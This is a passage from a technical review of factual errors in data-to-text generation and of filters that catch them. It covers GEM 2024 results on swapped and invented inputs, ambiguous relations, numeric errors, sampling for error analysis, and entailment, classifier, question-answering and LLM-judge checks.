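| RDFpyrealb | rules | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

Every system with a language model lost between 0.28 and 0.57 points on swapped inputs, while the score of the purely rule-based RDFpyrealb hardly changed. A seventh system, which used GPT-4 and covered only the WebNLG half, fell from 5.82 to 5.29. The three systems that also produced Spanish texts lost between 0.28 and 0.48 points in that language.

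The score of RDFpyrealb, which uses hand-written rules, did not fall, which suggests that raters weren't just reacting to absurd content. DCU-NLG-Small also starts from hand-written rules, but its score fell the most, which points to its T5 rewriting step as the cause.

Conflict with memorized facts can't be the whole explanation. If it were, scores would recover on invented inputs, because no model has memorized facts about a made-up name like Wonyer Lator. SaarLST's score nearly recovers, and DCU-NLG-PBN's recovers about halfway, but DipInfo-UniTo and OSU-CompLing score even lower on invented inputs than on swapped ones. This may be because an invented name gives no clue to what it refers to. For example, one input contains the made-up value "Horizon Stitcher", and a generator has to infer what kind of thing that is to build a natural sentence.

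SaarLST came first overall. For each input, it retrieves the WebNLG training examples that share the most relations with that input and adds them to the prompt. Jobanputra and Demberg, in *Team SaarLST at the GEM’24 D2T Task*, suggest that such examples help the model rely on the input instead of its memory. The ratings only weakly support this. On swapped inputs, SaarLST's ratings fell more than those of four of the other five systems, and DipInfo-UniTo scored higher. No system in the comparison used the same models without the retrieved examples, so the ratings can't isolate their effect.

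The scores are human ratings, not error rates. WebNLG's own human-written texts rarely add anything to the input, yet people gave them only 5.05 for containing nothing extra, and five of the seven systems scored higher on the same inputs. Sedoc and colleagues suspect that clumsy wording lowers people's ratings of accuracy. Comparing one system's scores across input types is therefore safer than comparing different systems.

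The LLM judges' scores reflected the problem much less clearly. Across the five systems with a language model, people's scores were on average 0.45 points lower on swapped inputs and the judges' were 0.15 lower, even though the judges were told to ignore whether the input was true. The judges may have detected the errors, but they gave most texts close to 7, which left little room for differences in score. On factual inputs, for example, people scored SaarLST 0.97 points above OSU-CompLing, while the judges scored it only 0.17 above. Whatever the reason for the smaller drop, a filter with a cut-off on these scores would treat swapped and factual inputs almost alike. The judges were o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so newer models may do better.

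### Relations absent from the training data

Early neural generators performed poorly on relations that were absent from their training data. Five of WebNLG's fifteen original subject areas occur only in the test set, so researchers can compare performance in familiar and unfamiliar areas. *Neural data-to-text generation* (Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports this comparison for several networks trained on WebNLG. One recurrent network that turned triples directly into text scored 57.20 in familiar areas and 6.25 in unfamiliar ones on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a text's word sequences match those of human-written texts. People's ratings of how well the network's texts expressed the data fell from 5.21 to 3.03 out of 7.

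The network's output could be unrelated to its input. Given four triples about Ace Wilder, a songwriter born in Sweden in 1982, it wrote about a test pilot born in both Willington and New York. Its training data had included two of the four relations, birthplace and occupation, but the two unseen relations were enough to make the whole text wrong.

Dividing the work into steps, such as ordering the facts and then choosing the words, reduced the drop in scores. The score of a recurrent network that worked this way fell only from 5.48 to 4.67. The rule-based system UPF-FORGe barely changed, from 5.35 to 5.24, but its developers had written it with all fifteen areas in mind, so none was really new to it.

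Pretraining on general text closed most of the gap, because the model learns from that text what many relation names mean. In *Mind the Labels*, Kasner, Konstas and Dušek (2022) fine-tuned BART on WebNLG and tested it on relations that WebNLG doesn't contain. An entailment model compared the outputs with human-written references and gave them an average entailment probability of 89 percent. Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset with a greater variety of relations raised this to 92 percent.

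By 2024 the pattern had partly reversed. GEM rated whether texts contained only information from the input. Averaged over all three input types, the two systems with hand-written rules scored clearly lower on new relations than on familiar ones, with RDFpyrealb falling from 5.47 to 5.00 and DCU-NLG-Small from 4.50 to 4.12. SaarLST rose from 5.50 to 5.81 and DipInfo-UniTo from 5.48 to 5.72, while the other two fine-tuned systems fell by about 0.15. Rules written for one set of relations may not suit another, but a language model can often infer what a new relation means from its name.

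Another explanation, from Sedoc and colleagues, is that the models were all trained on Wikipedia, which also contains most of the facts in the new Wikidata triples. If so, the models' advantage should disappear when the names are invented, and at first it appears to. The four systems that rely mainly on language models scored on average 0.26 points higher on new relations than on familiar ones when the inputs were factual, and 0.18 lower when they were invented. But RDFpyrealb, which was not trained on Wikipedia, shows a similar gap, scoring 0.27 points lower on new relations when the inputs were factual and 0.70 lower when they were invented. The invented Wikidata inputs may just have been harder to put into words.

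The two halves of the test also differ in that all the Wikidata inputs are about people. Of the 74 new relations, 17 have a direct equivalent in DBpedia. The results show that ordinary new relations like these are no longer a serious obstacle. They are less informative about specialised relations, such as those in a company's private database.

### Relation names with more than one reading

A relation's name can be ambiguous. The triple (Anna, godparent, Maria) could mean that Anna is Maria's godparent or that Maria is Anna's, and the generator has to guess which. A wrong guess produces a fluent sentence with the right names in it, so a reader has little reason to doubt it. Kasner and colleagues also give the example of "country", which can mean that a person was born in a country or that a building stands there, though the subject usually shows which is meant.

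One study collected human descriptions of 4,097 single triples, covering 1,522 relations from three knowledge graphs, to measure how much generators depend on relation names. BART was fine-tuned on some of the relations and tested on others. When the relation names were hidden during the test, the average entailment probability fell from 92 to 67 percent, and the probability of a contradiction rose from 3.5 to 15 percent. The model still often guessed the relation correctly from the two entities alone, since a person and a city, for example, suggest only a few possible relations.

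A baseline that only copied out the subject, relation and object, as in "Anna godparent Maria", scored 91 percent without resolving the ambiguity, so the model's 92 percent isn't evidence that it resolves ambiguous names. Adding a written definition of each relation to the input didn't raise the score. Definitions may not help, or this measure may not detect the improvement.

A model can reverse a relation even when the relation's name is clear. Sedoc and colleagues reproduce a text in which Marcus Aurelius supervised Alexander of Cotiaeum, although the input lists him as Alexander's student. Instructions can make such errors more likely. Priyanka and colleagues told the models in their prompt that relations are undirected and should be expressed in the most natural way, which leaves the model to choose the direction of an ambiguous relation.

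Tables have similar problems. RotoWire's column headings are abbreviations that give a model almost no help, and *T2R-bench* found reports that used the wrong column because the model had misread a complex header. Recent models still struggle with coded labels. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) had models write database queries to answer questions about government figures. The most frequent mistakes concerned dimensions, the categories by which a table divides its figures, such as region or age group. Claude 5 left out a needed dimension in 19 percent of its queries and included an unnecessary one in 21 percent, compared with 18 and 14 percent for GPT 6. A text based on such a query can report the result accurately and still answer the wrong question.

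### Numbers, comparisons and totals

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) asked three people who regularly watched or played basketball to check 21 game stories written by three neural generators. The stories averaged 289 words. The checkers found 418 errors, about 20 per story. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 were wrong names and 80 were other wrong words, such as a claim that a team "out-scored" opponents who had scored more. Sports stories are full of numbers, so these counts don't show that a given number is more likely to be wrong than a given name.

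Some of the errors involved a small calculation. For example, the systems almost always misused the term "double-double", which means that a basketball player reached ten or more in exactly two of five statistics, such as points and rebounds. A generator can't copy this from the table, so it has to check each of the five values and count how many are at least ten.

Large language models make fewer mistakes than these early systems, but they still misquote figures. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) tested them on answering questions about tables, checking claims against them and describing them in text. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, misquoted table values at rates from 6 to 46 percent. A model that had written a wrong value often repeated it instead of using the one in the table. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer such errors.

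Error rates also vary with the type of statement. *FreshTab* (2025) had six models write statements about recent Wikipedia tables and used TAPEX, an automatic checker, to check whether the tables supported them. The averages below are for its English test set.

| Kind of statement | Average accuracy | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Position in a ranking, such as "third" | 92% | 84–97% |
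| Single fact from the table | 91% | 85–95% |
| Total or average | 89% | 83–94% |
| Highest or lowest | 86% | 81–89% |
| Count | 83% | 73–89% |
| Comparison | 82% | 76–86% |
| Only one of its kind | 82% | 74–93% |
| True of every row | 64% | 44–75% |
| Negation | 59% | 54–66% |

A statement about every row is false if a single row is an exception, so the model has to check them all. A negative statement, such as "no team won twice", often requires the same kind of search. The checker has to do this work too, and some of the low scores may come from its mistakes rather than the model's.

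The good result for totals is surprising because other studies have found errors in them. *TABVERSE* (2026), which inspected answers from models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, describes totals that were slightly off because the model had skipped a row or counted it twice. It also found comparisons made within the wrong group of rows. In an example from *ASTRA* (2026), a model retrieved the right 14 numbers but gave their sum as 48,154 instead of about 51,596. Long sums, like long inputs, give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that handles each number correctly 99 percent of the time will get all 14 right only 87 percent of the time.

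In *ASTRA*'s own method, the model writes code to calculate the answer instead of doing the arithmetic itself. This removes addition errors, but the model can still choose the wrong numbers to add. In the official statistics benchmark, the database does the arithmetic, yet 5 percent of GPT 6's valid queries, 9 percent of Claude 5's, and 20 percent of Llama 4's used the wrong aggregation, such as a sum where the question needed an average.

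### Missing values, formats and units

Many of the basketball errors began with a gap in the data. The generators received each team's points per quarter and for the whole game, but not per half. One story wrongly had the Raptors "out-scoring the Heat 64-52 in the first half alone", although adding the first two quarters would have given the correct score. Other gaps could not be filled from the data. One story credited Hassan Whiteside with 37 points over two games when he had scored 33, and the generator had no data from the earlier game. The systems also named the next opponent without any information about future fixtures, probably because the match reports in their training data often name it.

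Thomson and Reiter counted only untrue statements as errors, so their total of 418 would not include a correct guess about the next opponent. Counting unfaithful statements as well would have given a higher total.

Blank cells cause errors even when the task is only to count them. One model in *ASTRA*'s comparison checked a table row by row for empty values and reported 29 when there were 26, and it had listed some filled cells as empty. A generator that makes this mistake while writing may report that a value is unavailable when the table gives it, and a reader could easily mistake this error for caution.

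Values can also be present but hard to interpret. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) tested agents, models that can write and run code, on untidy real-world data. The agents misread dates that put the day first, and sometimes treated a figure such as "1,234,567" as text instead of a number. In some collections, the year each table covered appeared only in a separate description, and the agents picked the wrong table. Missing units pose a similar risk. If a weather record gives the wind speed as 12, a generator that writes "12 miles per hour" has added a unit the record doesn't give, and if the station measured in metres per second, the text understates the wind by more than half.

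### Finding the weak spots of a particular system

These results come from particular generators and data, so anyone who runs a system has to find out which inputs cause its errors. The usual method is to have people label errors in a sample of its texts, then compare error rates across groups of inputs, called slices. A program can assign most inputs to slices before the system generates any text, by counting triples, finding blank fields and checking whether a relation occurs in the training data or the prompt's examples. Inputs that contradict what the model learned in training are harder to spot, but swapping names between records, as GEM did, creates test cases. Comparisons and totals appear only in the finished text, so the labellers have to mark them.

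A random sample will contain too few rare inputs. Only 45 of WebNLG's 1,862 test graphs have six or seven triples, so a random sample of 500 would include about 12 of them. It is better to draw a fixed number from each slice and weight each slice's error rate by its share of real inputs. Suppose long inputs make up 5 percent of the total and lead to errors 30 percent of the time, while the rest lead to errors 4 percent of the time. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 4 = 5.3 percent, and long inputs account for 28 percent of the errors.

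How many texts each slice needs depends on the difference it should reveal. For two slices of equal size with true error rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation is:

texts per slice ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This number gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The table applies it to the rates for short and long inputs in the study by Priyanka and colleagues.

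| Generator | Error rates to tell apart | Labelled texts per slice |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 8% and 26% | about 65 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 5% and 12% | about 250 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% and 5% | about 1,500 |

The better the generator, the more labeled texts it takes to find the inputs on which it tends to fail. Even a large test set can contain too few texts of one kind to measure their error rate well. T5-large failed on 31 percent of graphs with five triples and 22 percent of those with six or seven, but this doesn't establish that the longer inputs were easier. The second figure is 10 failures in 45 texts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 36 percent. If people find no errors in n texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so it takes 300 error-free texts to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

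Comparing many slices produces false positives. If ten properties have no effect and a team tests each at the 5 percent level, at least one will appear to matter 40 percent of the time, assuming the tests are independent. A second sample from the suspicious slice will usually show whether the effect is real. Properties also overlap. A long input is more likely to contain a blank field or an ambiguous relation, so a fair test of blank fields compares inputs of the same length.

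Careful labelling is expensive. Thomson and Reiter spent about 30 dollars and half an hour of a researcher's time on each basketball story, so labelling two slices of 65 such stories each would cost 3,900 dollars and take 65 hours. Short WebNLG texts take much less work. Using one labeller instead of three would save money but miss errors. Thomson and Reiter accepted only labellers who could find at least 70 percent of the known errors in a test story, yet one of the three overlooked 42 of the 184 wrong numbers that the other two had marked.

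## Filters that compare the text with the data

A filter that compares a text with its source data needs nothing else, so it works with any generator, even one that its owner offers only as an online service. The difficulty is that a triple and a sentence express the same fact in different forms. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, give a small example with two triples:

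- (Blue Spice, eat type, pub)
- (Blue Spice, area, riverside)

The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." It states the area, omits that Blue Spice is a pub, and adds the claim that children are welcome. Seven kinds of filter would each handle this text differently.

### Rules that look for expected values

The simplest method searches the text for the values it should contain. For each value, someone lists the words that can express it, often as regular expressions (search patterns that can match several wordings). If the text has no match for a value in the data, the program reports an omission. If the text has words for a value that isn't in the data, it reports an added or changed fact. Here it would find "riverside" but not "pub", and a pattern linking "kids" to the attribute "family-friendly" would detect the addition.

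Rules work well when there are few possible values and the wording is predictable. Dušek and Kasner tested a script of regular expressions on E2E restaurant descriptions that experts had labelled. The script caught every wrong text, both in the output of one generator and in texts written by people. Its flags were right 95 percent of the time on the generator's texts, but only 78 percent of the time on the texts written by people, who vary their wording more.

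WebNLG is much harder to cover than E2E. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues count 411 relations and 3,622 entities in WebNLG, compared with 7 relations and 78 entities in E2E. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (Harkous, Groves and Saffari, 2020) tested existing matching rules on WebNLG's human-written texts, and only 41 percent passed. People often rephrase values, for example by writing "UK" where the data has "United Kingdom". The rules passed 58 percent of the texts from Harkous and colleagues' own generator, which suggests that texts are more likely to pass if they copy values word for word.

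*Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2021) proposes a measure that checks whether the text mentions the entities in the graph. Such a check doesn't establish that the text relates those entities correctly, so a sentence that swaps a teacher and a student would pass.

A house style makes the word lists easier to compile. In *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022) built a dictionary for Spanish weather reports from the style guide of Galicia's weather service, which lists the accepted words for each kind of weather and region. The guide doesn't cover times of day, so they searched for simple expressions such as "morning" and probably missed others. A mismatch with the data isn't always a serious mistake. One generated report forecast hail, which wasn't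 in the table, but a meteorologist judged this acceptable because rain across the whole region can bring hail in places.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model can recognise many paraphrases without a list of them. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Dušek and Kasner used RoBERTa-large, a language model that other researchers had already fine-tuned on general entailment examples. Their filter has three steps:

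1. Turn each triple into a sentence with a template, such as "[subject] is located in the [object]".
2. Test whether the generated text entails each of these sentences. A failure counts as an omission.
3. Join the sentences and test whether together they entail the generated text. A failure means that the text contains an added or changed fact.

A test succeeds if entailment is the most probable of the three outcomes. The Blue Spice text gives these results:

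| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | omission |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | correct |
| Both template sentences | Generated text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | added or changed fact |

The lowest entailment probability, 0.04, serves as a confidence score for the whole text.

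The filter can't reliably distinguish an added fact from a changed one. The data contains nothing about children, so the correct outcome in the last row is "neutral", but the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.72. For a changed fact, the filter would also report both an omission and an unsupported statement, as it does here. If the text placed Blue Spice in the city centre, it would not entail the riverside sentence, and the data would not entail the text. The filter also doesn't show which words are wrong, because step 3 tests the generated text as a whole.

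Testing for omissions makes sense only if the text is supposed to express every triple. For a basketball report that includes only a few numbers from a large table, Dušek and Kasner suggest checking only whether the data entails the text, unless the system records which facts it selected.

The filter's flag precision depends heavily on its templates. On the generated E2E texts, the filter with eight handwritten templates caught 95 percent of the wrong texts, with a flag precision of 84 percent. With a generic template, "The [relation] of [subject] is [object]", it caught 97 percent, but flag precision fell to 36 percent. These figures imply that the share of correct texts it wrongly flagged rose from about 2 to 18 percent.

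On WebNLG, the filter agreed with crowdworkers' ratings on 77.5 percent of texts. Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the filter right in 42. If those 100 are typical, its accuracy was closer to 87 percent. Some of the remaining errors came from templates. For nationality, the program had extracted "[subject] was [object]", which works for "French" but not for "United States". On E2E, the filter also rejected reasonable interpretations, such as "cheap" for a price below £20.

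### Classifiers trained on corrupted pairs

A classifier trained on data-to-text examples can take triples without templates. It needs examples of both correct and wrong texts, but people have labelled relatively few, so researchers automatically introduce errors into correct pairs of data and text.

Harkous and colleagues made four kinds of faulty text:

- For an omission, they deleted the shortest sentence.
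- For a repetition, they copied a sentence to another place in the text.
- For an added fact, they inserted a sentence from another training text.
- For a changed fact, they replaced a value in the text with another value from the same data.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to choose between these four labels and "accurate". On new examples corrupted in the same way, its average F1 scores were 97 to 98 percent. On 120 WebNLG texts that two of the researchers had labelled, it was right 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the matching rules. The sample deliberately included many texts on which the classifier and the rules disagreed, so neither figure estimates accuracy on ordinary output. Real errors are also likely to be harder to spot than artificial ones. A sentence from another text usually concerns a different subject, whereas the statement about bringing children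 fits naturally into a description of Blue Spice.

In *FactSpotter*, Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu (2023) trained a classifier to decide only whether a text expresses one given triple. A correct example pairs (The Myth of Sisyphus, author, Albert Camus) with "The Myth of Sisyphus was written by Albert Camus". To make a wrong example, their program either changes the author in the triple to Simone de Beauvoir or shortens the sentence to "The Myth of Sisyphus was written". The classifier worked best when 90 percent of the wrong examples had an altered triple and 10 percent had an altered text. It uses a small, fast language model and was right on 95 to 99 percent of test pairs from five collections.

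FactSpotter scores a text by averaging over all the triples in the data. For the Blue Spice text, the triple about the area should score high and the one about the pub low. The statement about children would get no score, because no triple mentions them. Even so, FactSpotter's scores correlated at 0.96 with people's ratings of whether texts contained only relevant facts.

That correlation is based on the average scores of 16 competing systems, not on scores for individual texts. Systems that covered the data well also tended to avoid irrelevant statements, and people's average ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.93, so FactSpotter could rank the systems correctly on irrelevant statements without detecting any. A filter has to judge one text at a time, so correlations across individual texts are a better guide to how it will perform.

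### Extracting triples and comparing graphs

A filter can turn the text into data rather than the reverse. *KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) prompts a language model to find the entities in a text, merge different mentions of the same entity and list the relations between the entities. The Blue Spice text might yield (Blue Spice, area, riverside) and (Blue Spice, suitable for, kids).

For each extracted triple, the program finds the most similar source triple by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then groups labels with similar meanings so that different wordings count as the same. A graph kernel, a formula that compares each node together with its neighbours, gives the two graphs a similarity score from 0 to 1. The program flags the text if the score is below a threshold.

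Each step can introduce errors. The program drops source triples that aren't the best match for anything in the text, so it can fail to detect facts the text leaves out. Grouping similar labels may also hide a changed fact if the right and wrong values have similar embeddings, as two Polish cities might.

Extraction is a particular weak point. Some extractors use a fixed list of relations, which makes the triples easier to compare with a database but misses any fact whose relation isn't on the list. Others, as *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains, take the relation from the words between subject and object, so "was born in" then has to be matched with "birth place". *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that comparisons based on Abstract Meaning Representation, a standard way of writing a sentence's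 meaning as a graph, become unreliable when the parser makes mistakes. Small differences between two graphs can also be unimportant.

Haskins and Adams tested their method on two collections of news summaries, so the source was also text. The method's balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of correct texts passed, was 76 percent on one collection and 71 percent on the other. They chose the thresholds that gave the best results on those collections, so the method would probably do worse on new texts.

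An earlier method, GraphEval, also extracts triples from the generated text but uses an entailment model to check each one against the source. In Haskins and Adams's comparison, it raised the average balanced accuracy of three entailment models from 65 to 71 percent, 62 to 72 percent and 75 to 79 percent. Checking each triple separately also shows which statement failed, unlike Dušek and Kasner's test of the whole text.

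Some question-answering systems return nodes from a knowledge graph instead of sentences, so there is no text to extract statements from. For these systems, *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) trains a small network to judge each answer from its position in the graph and its relevance to the question. The network's F1 scores on three test sets were between 82 and 87 percent. It trains a separate network for each combination of answering model and retrieval method, because each combination makes its own errors.

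### Asking and answering questions

*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) uses questions to compare the text with the data. One model generates questions about the text, and another tries to answer them from the data. "Who can you bring to Blue Spice?" has no answer in the two triples, which reveals the added fact. The method also generates questions about the data and tries to answer them from the text. "What type of place is Blue Spice?" has no answer there, which reveals the omission.

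The score depends on whether the answers have similar meanings, because their wording often differs. For example, the data may give France as a person's place of birth, while the text describes that person as French.

Few collections contain questions about triples, so Rebuffel and colleagues built their own in four steps:

1. They trained a model to write questions using SQuAD, a collection of questions and answers about ordinary text.
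2. The model wrote questions about the human-written texts in a data-to-text collection.
3. They paired each question and answer with the source data for that text.
4. They fine-tuned T5 on these examples to ask and answer questions about data.

The third step relies on the texts being faithful to the data. If a text adds someone's age, the new collection will contain a question about age whose answer isn't in the data. Data-QuestEval's scores correlated with people's ratings of meaning at 0.74 on WebNLG, but only at 0.18 on WikiBio, whose texts are much noisier. WikiBio's tables are also about ten times larger, so noise may not be the only reason for the lower correlation.

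Kim and colleagues used Data-QuestEval as a filter when building their collection of sentences and automatically extracted triples. They kept pairs that scored at least 0.3, which removed less than 2 percent and left 5.95 million. They took this as evidence that the extraction had worked well, but a filter that misses most errors would also remove few pairs. When Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested Data-QuestEval on E2E outputs, it caught 14 percent of the texts that people had labelled as missing information, while Dušek and Kasner's entailment filter caught 90 percent.

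### Yes/no questions for an LLM judge

A large language model can compare data and text from a prompt alone. If the prompt asks for one overall score, a low score gives little indication of what is wrong. Priyanka and colleagues therefore used BinEval, which splits the assessment into yes/no questions and asks for a short explanation of each answer. The Blue Spice example would need five questions, three about faithfulness and one for each of its two triples.

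The judges' answers about individual triples were close to the human labels. T5-large left out at least one triple in 11 of 110 texts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 10 of these texts and GLM-5.3-Flash found 9, and both named the same missing triples as the human annotator. On the questions about values and relations, people recorded ten failures. DeepSeek found all ten and GLM found eight, but both judges missed most added facts.

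The two judges agreed more on texts from the fine-tuned generators. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62 and 0.68 for those generators but only 0.32 to 0.45 for the prompted ones. Priyanka and colleagues conclude that the judges agree where there are real errors, while each raises its own false alarms elsewhere. Withholding a text only when both judges flag it should therefore avoid many false alarms, but it would also miss errors that only one judge finds.

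A judge can also assess parts of a text separately. *ClaimVer* (2024) prompts a model to label each span of text as supported by the triples, contradicted by them or neither. These labels correspond to the three outcomes of an entailment model, but each applies to a particular phrase, so a person can see what to check.

Prompted models can flag far too many texts. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to list the mismatches in E2E outputs, and it passed none of them as correct. It caught 99.8 percent of the texts that people had labelled as missing something, but only 25 percent of its flags for missing content were right.

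### A model that lists each mismatch

XQDT, the fine-tuned model behind the Marie Curie example, outputs a list of labelled facts. For Blue Spice, the right output would mark the area as correct, the pub as omitted, and a fact such as (Blue Spice, family-friendly, yes) as added. The list can also guide a correction.

Like the classifiers of Harkous and FactSpotter's developers, XQDT learns from artificial errors. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues made theirs mostly by editing the data and leaving the text alone:

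- **Omissions:** They add triples that the text doesn't express. Some come from another graph that shares an entity or relation with the original. Others are invented by changing two elements of an existing triple and keeping the third.
- **Added facts:** They delete a triple from the data but keep the sentence that expresses it. Alternatively, they join two related texts and keep the data for only one.
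- **Changed facts:** They replace one element of a triple or swap its subject and object. They don't swap relations such as "sibling", which mean the same in both directions.

For example, one text describes a dish that contains almond "of the Rosales order". Deleting the triple (Almond, order, Rosales) from the data turns that phrase into an added fact. The sentence is still fluent and on topic, so the model has to compare it with the data to find the error.

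When inventing triples, the program chooses replacements that occur in similar contexts but rejects those too close in meaning to the original, since a near-synonym might not create an error. It also shuffles the sentences and triples so that their positions don't reveal the answer.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues checked 180 of the artificial examples by hand. The intended error was present and correctly labelled in 94 percent, but 14 percent also contained an unlabelled error. On test examples made by the same process, the best version of XQDT reached an average F1 of 92 percent, compared with 59 percent for a prompted GPT-5.1. This comparison favours XQDT because it had trained on thousands of errors of the same kinds.

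### Agreement with human ratings

Human ratings of real outputs are a fairer test. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's F1 scores and people's ratings of individual texts. This measures how similarly the two sets of scores rank the texts.

| Method | WebNLG texts rated for precision and recall | Texts from the WebNLG 2020 competition |
|---|---|---|
| XQDT (8-billion-parameter version) | 0.90 | 0.63 |
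| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Data-QuestEval | 0.63 | 0.63 |

XQDT is clearly ahead on the first set, but the four methods are almost equal on the second. Raters in the 2020 competition did not score precision and recall directly, so Efimov-Zhang and colleagues estimated these from ratings of correctness, relevance and coverage. Noise in those ratings may limit how well any method can do. The result on the first set depends on the version of XQDT, since other versions, including some larger ones, scored as low as 0.63.

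XQDT had little advantage in two further tests. On KELM, a collection of automatically generated texts, it scored an F1 of 69 percent for finding individual errors, against 68 percent for GPT-5.1, although the annotators had started from XQDT's own list of errors. On the E2E outputs, the entailment filter was slightly better at finding texts with missing or changed facts, with an F1 of 77.5 percent against 75.7 percent for XQDT. E2E suits the entailment filter because a few handwritten templates cover all the data.

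*Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing 29 automatic measures on two sets of 100 texts. One set came from the WebNLG 2017 competition, and the other contained new texts about people and cities that could not have been in any measure's training data. Three people rated how accurately each text represented its triples. The table gives each measure's Pearson correlation with their average rating, using the original triples as input.

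| Measure | What it compares | WebNLG 2017 | New texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three LLM judges combined | prompted ratings from 1 to 3 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Command-r-plus alone | prompted ratings from 1 to 3 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| BLEURT | a trained model's estimate of similarity | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| SBERT (cosine) | embeddings | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | shared words | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Jaccard similarity | shared words | 0.29 | −0.01 |

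Measures based on shared words performed poorly, because a text can use all the right words and still connect them wrongly. The highest correlation was 0.733, for BLEURT on the new texts after a program replaced the special characters in the triples with spaces. With 100 texts, that result is consistent with a true correlation from about 0.63 to 0.81, so the test can't show which of the leading measures is best.

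Replacing those characters reduced the LLM judges' combined correlation on WebNLG from 0.64 to 0.37, but hardly changed it on the new texts. Huidrom and colleagues think the judges had almost certainly been trained on WebNLG, and that the new format made it harder for them to recognise which data and text belonged together. Results on well-known test sets may therefore depend partly on memorisation.

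Huidrom and colleagues describe their best correlations as the current ceiling for this task. However, their 29 measures didn't include the entailment filter, FactSpotter or Data-QuestEval, and XQDT came later. A measure's correlation with ratings also doesn't directly show what share of false statements it would catch. It can follow the ratings well by ranking terrible texts below mediocre ones, yet fail to separate a text with one wrong date from a perfect one.

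### What a new domain requires

Moving a filter to a new kind of data takes different preparation for each method.

| Method | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Matching rules | Patterns for the values and relations in the data |
| Entailment | A sentence template for each relation |
| Classifiers trained on corrupted pairs, and XQDT | Thousands of faithful pairs of data and text, unless an existing model transfers |
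| Graph comparison | A way to match relation names, and a similarity threshold |
| Questions and answers | Pairs of data and text from a similar domain |
| LLM judge | A prompt |

Rules are practical for a weather service with 20 kinds of weather, but not for a database that has hundreds of relations and changes every month. Templates take less work, since each new relation needs only one sentence, but they should be written with care. On WebNLG, Dušek and Kasner extracted templates automatically from training texts and got 77.5 percent accuracy, barely above the 76.8 percent they got with the generic template.

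A company just starting to generate text may have no pairs of data and faithful text to train a classifier on. Automatically matched collections are a poor substitute, because a classifier trained with their noisy pairs labelled as correct learns to accept facts that are not in the data. Even with the cleaned version of E2E, Efimov-Zhang and colleagues used another automatic measure to remove doubtful pairs before making their artificial errors.

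A classifier trained on one dataset may still be useful on another. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained two mid-sized versions of XQDT on WebNLG alone. These versions' F1 scores for recognising correct E2E texts and E2E texts with missing content were within 0.6 points of the scores of versions also trained on E2E. When Data-QuestEval used question models trained on E2E, its correlation on WebNLG fell only from 0.74 to 0.72, but its correlation on WikiBio was not statistically significant. WebNLG and E2E both pair small sets of facts with short texts, so a filter that transfers between them may not work on large tables.

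An LLM judge needs the least preparation, but someone still has to label a sample of real outputs to check whether it flags too much or too little. Methods that produce a score also need labelled outputs to set the threshold. Haskins and Adams found that the best threshold was 0.15 on one collection of news summaries and 0.5 on the other, even though both drew on the same news source.

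## Filters that read the model's uncertainty or hidden states

As a language model writes, it computes a probability for every possible next word. Its inner layers also produce long lists of numbers called hidden states. Some filters look for signs of error in these probabilities or hidden states instead of checking the text against the data. For text written from data, word probabilities and repeated sampling are weak signals of error. Classifiers that use hidden states work much better, but they need thousands of texts in which people have labelled the errors.

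### Word probabilities

A model that lacks a fact tends to spread its probability over many possible words, so *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) treats improbable words as a sign of error. A filter can score a sentence by the average or highest value of −ln p across its words, where p is each word's probability.

Suppose a model writes "Arthur Morry died in Brisbane aged 79", giving each of the first six words a probability of 0.9 and "79" a probability of 0.05. The negative log probabilities are 0.11 for each of the first six words and 3.00 for "79", so the average is 0.52. A correct sentence whose words all have a probability of 0.6 has almost the same average, 0.51. The highest value distinguishes the two sentences, since it is 3.00 in the first and 0.51 in the second, and it also identifies the age as the word the model was least sure of.

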